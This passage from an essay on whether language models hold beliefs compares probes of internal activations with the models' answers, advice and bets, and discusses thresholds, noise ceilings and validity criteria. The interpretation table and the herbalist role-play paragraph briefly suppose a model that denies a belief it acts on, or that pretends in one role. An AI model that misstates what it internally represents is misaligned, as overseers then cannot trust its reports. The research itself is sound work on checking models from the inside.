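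This is direct evidence that probes and answers can carry different information. It does not show that combining them gives a better estimate of what the model believes, because Liu and colleagues scored everything against the facts. If GPT-J sincerely believed that Sting was a police officer, the combined answer would describe that belief less accurately, even though it was closer to the facts.

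The probes also had an advantage in the comparison because they learned from many labelled examples, while the models received no extra training. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on one dataset and 4.0 on another, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the third.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models know without expressing it. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the candidates are two versions of Mary Shelley's name and four other authors, which makes eight pairs. If the model's token probabilities rank five pairs correctly, its external knowledge is 5/8. If a probe ranks seven correctly,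 its internal knowledge is 7/8, which is 40% higher. A model has hidden knowledge when an internal score does better than every score that uses only the model's output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. Internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than external knowledge, but the gap ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

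People can recognise a name in a list even when they could not recall it unaided. Similarly, the model may have information it can use only when someone supplies the answer, which need not involve concealment. The size of the gap is less certain, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores, which come from the model's outputs, were not trained. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only a few of the many possible external scores, and a better one might close some of the gap.

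*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an example of this in a reasoning task. Models judged whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Researchers could rank the conclusions by the difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" just before it chose its answer. This ranking separated valid conclusions from invalid ones at 0.887, where 1 would be perfect. No probe was necessary because the information had reached the output scores and was lost only when the model chose its answer.

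A badly placed threshold can cause this. If the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is −1 for every valid conclusion and −3 for every invalid one, the difference separates the two perfectly. But "no" always has the higher score, so the model always answers "no", and someone who saw only the answers would find no knowledge.

The same problem affects comparisons between probes and answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones in Qwen 2.5 7B with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The study calls this a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones, while the 45.1% depends on the model's threshold for raising an alarm. A model could rank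 every case perfectly and still catch only 45% of the dangerous ones if its threshold were too high. A fairer comparison would set the probe to raise as many false alarms as the model and count how many dangerous cases each caught.

A threshold may not explain everything. The study also reports that mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors, so the model may not be using the state that the probe found.

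### Interpreting a mixed set of results

Take the statement "Grapefruit can interfere with some statins", and suppose a researcher has tested it in four ways. She has asked the model directly, watched it advise patients, applied a probe and edited the activations that the probe reads. Some of the possible patterns are:

| Direct answer | Advice to patients | Probe | Effect of editing | What this suggests |
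|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Warns them | True | A push towards "false" stops the warnings | Belief, or a state such as acceptance that has similar effects |
| False | Warns them | True | A push towards "false" stops the warnings | A belief that the model denies when asked |
| True | Does not warn them | False | None | A sentence the model has learned to repeat |
| True | Warns them | False | None | A belief that the probe misses, or several separate habits |
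| False | Does not warn them | True | None | Information that the model does not use |
| False | Does not warn them | True | A stronger push towards "true" starts the warnings | Information too weak to affect the advice, or an edit that works through an unusual pathway |

The researcher can follow up each reading with another test. If the model denies the claim but warns patients, she could ask again in a neutral conversation to see whether the denial depends on pressure. If the model's answers and advice agree but the probe disagrees with them, she could probe other layers.

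All four results can also change together when the setting changes. If the model plays a herbalist who thinks grapefruit is harmless, it may deny the interaction, stop warning patients and produce activations that the probe classifies as "false". The methods would then agree in each role, but they would not show whether the model has two sets of beliefs or is pretending in one of them.

### Whether to keep the word "belief"

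Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods disagree: neither method measures the trait, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The last explanation fits fragmented belief.

The physicist Percy Bridgman took the stricter view that each way of measuring defines a different concept, which should have its own name. We would then need separate terms, such as "report-belief", "bet-belief" and "probe-belief". Campbell and Fiske reject this view for psychology at its present stage and ask only for some agreement between methods. Their standard suits language models better, because people's words and actions do not match perfectly either, even though people have beliefs.

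Noise also limits how much agreement to expect between methods. If repeated bets correlate with one another at 0.7 and repeated probe readings at 0.6, the correlation between bets and probe readings can reach only about √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.65, even if both measure the same belief. A correlation of 0.55 would then be a good result.

If the methods still disagreed after researchers had allowed for noise, corrected the thresholds and applied every method in the same context, that would be a reason to drop the word "belief". In a 1936 psychology study, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no more strongly than they correlated with parts of a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the results gave no support for social intelligence as a separate trait. Similarly, if a model's bets on grapefruit agreed with a probe's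 readings for grapefruit no better than with the probe's readings for unrelated claims, the results would give no support for applying "belief" to that model.

Wilder argues that researchers need to know whether this happens, because people would otherwise rely on intuitions about belief and desire that do not work for these systems. Researchers could still describe the results in narrower terms. For example, a doctor choosing a model for her clinic could learn that it contains information about grapefruit and states it when asked, but does not use it when advising patients. She could then reject the model without settling whether it believes anything.
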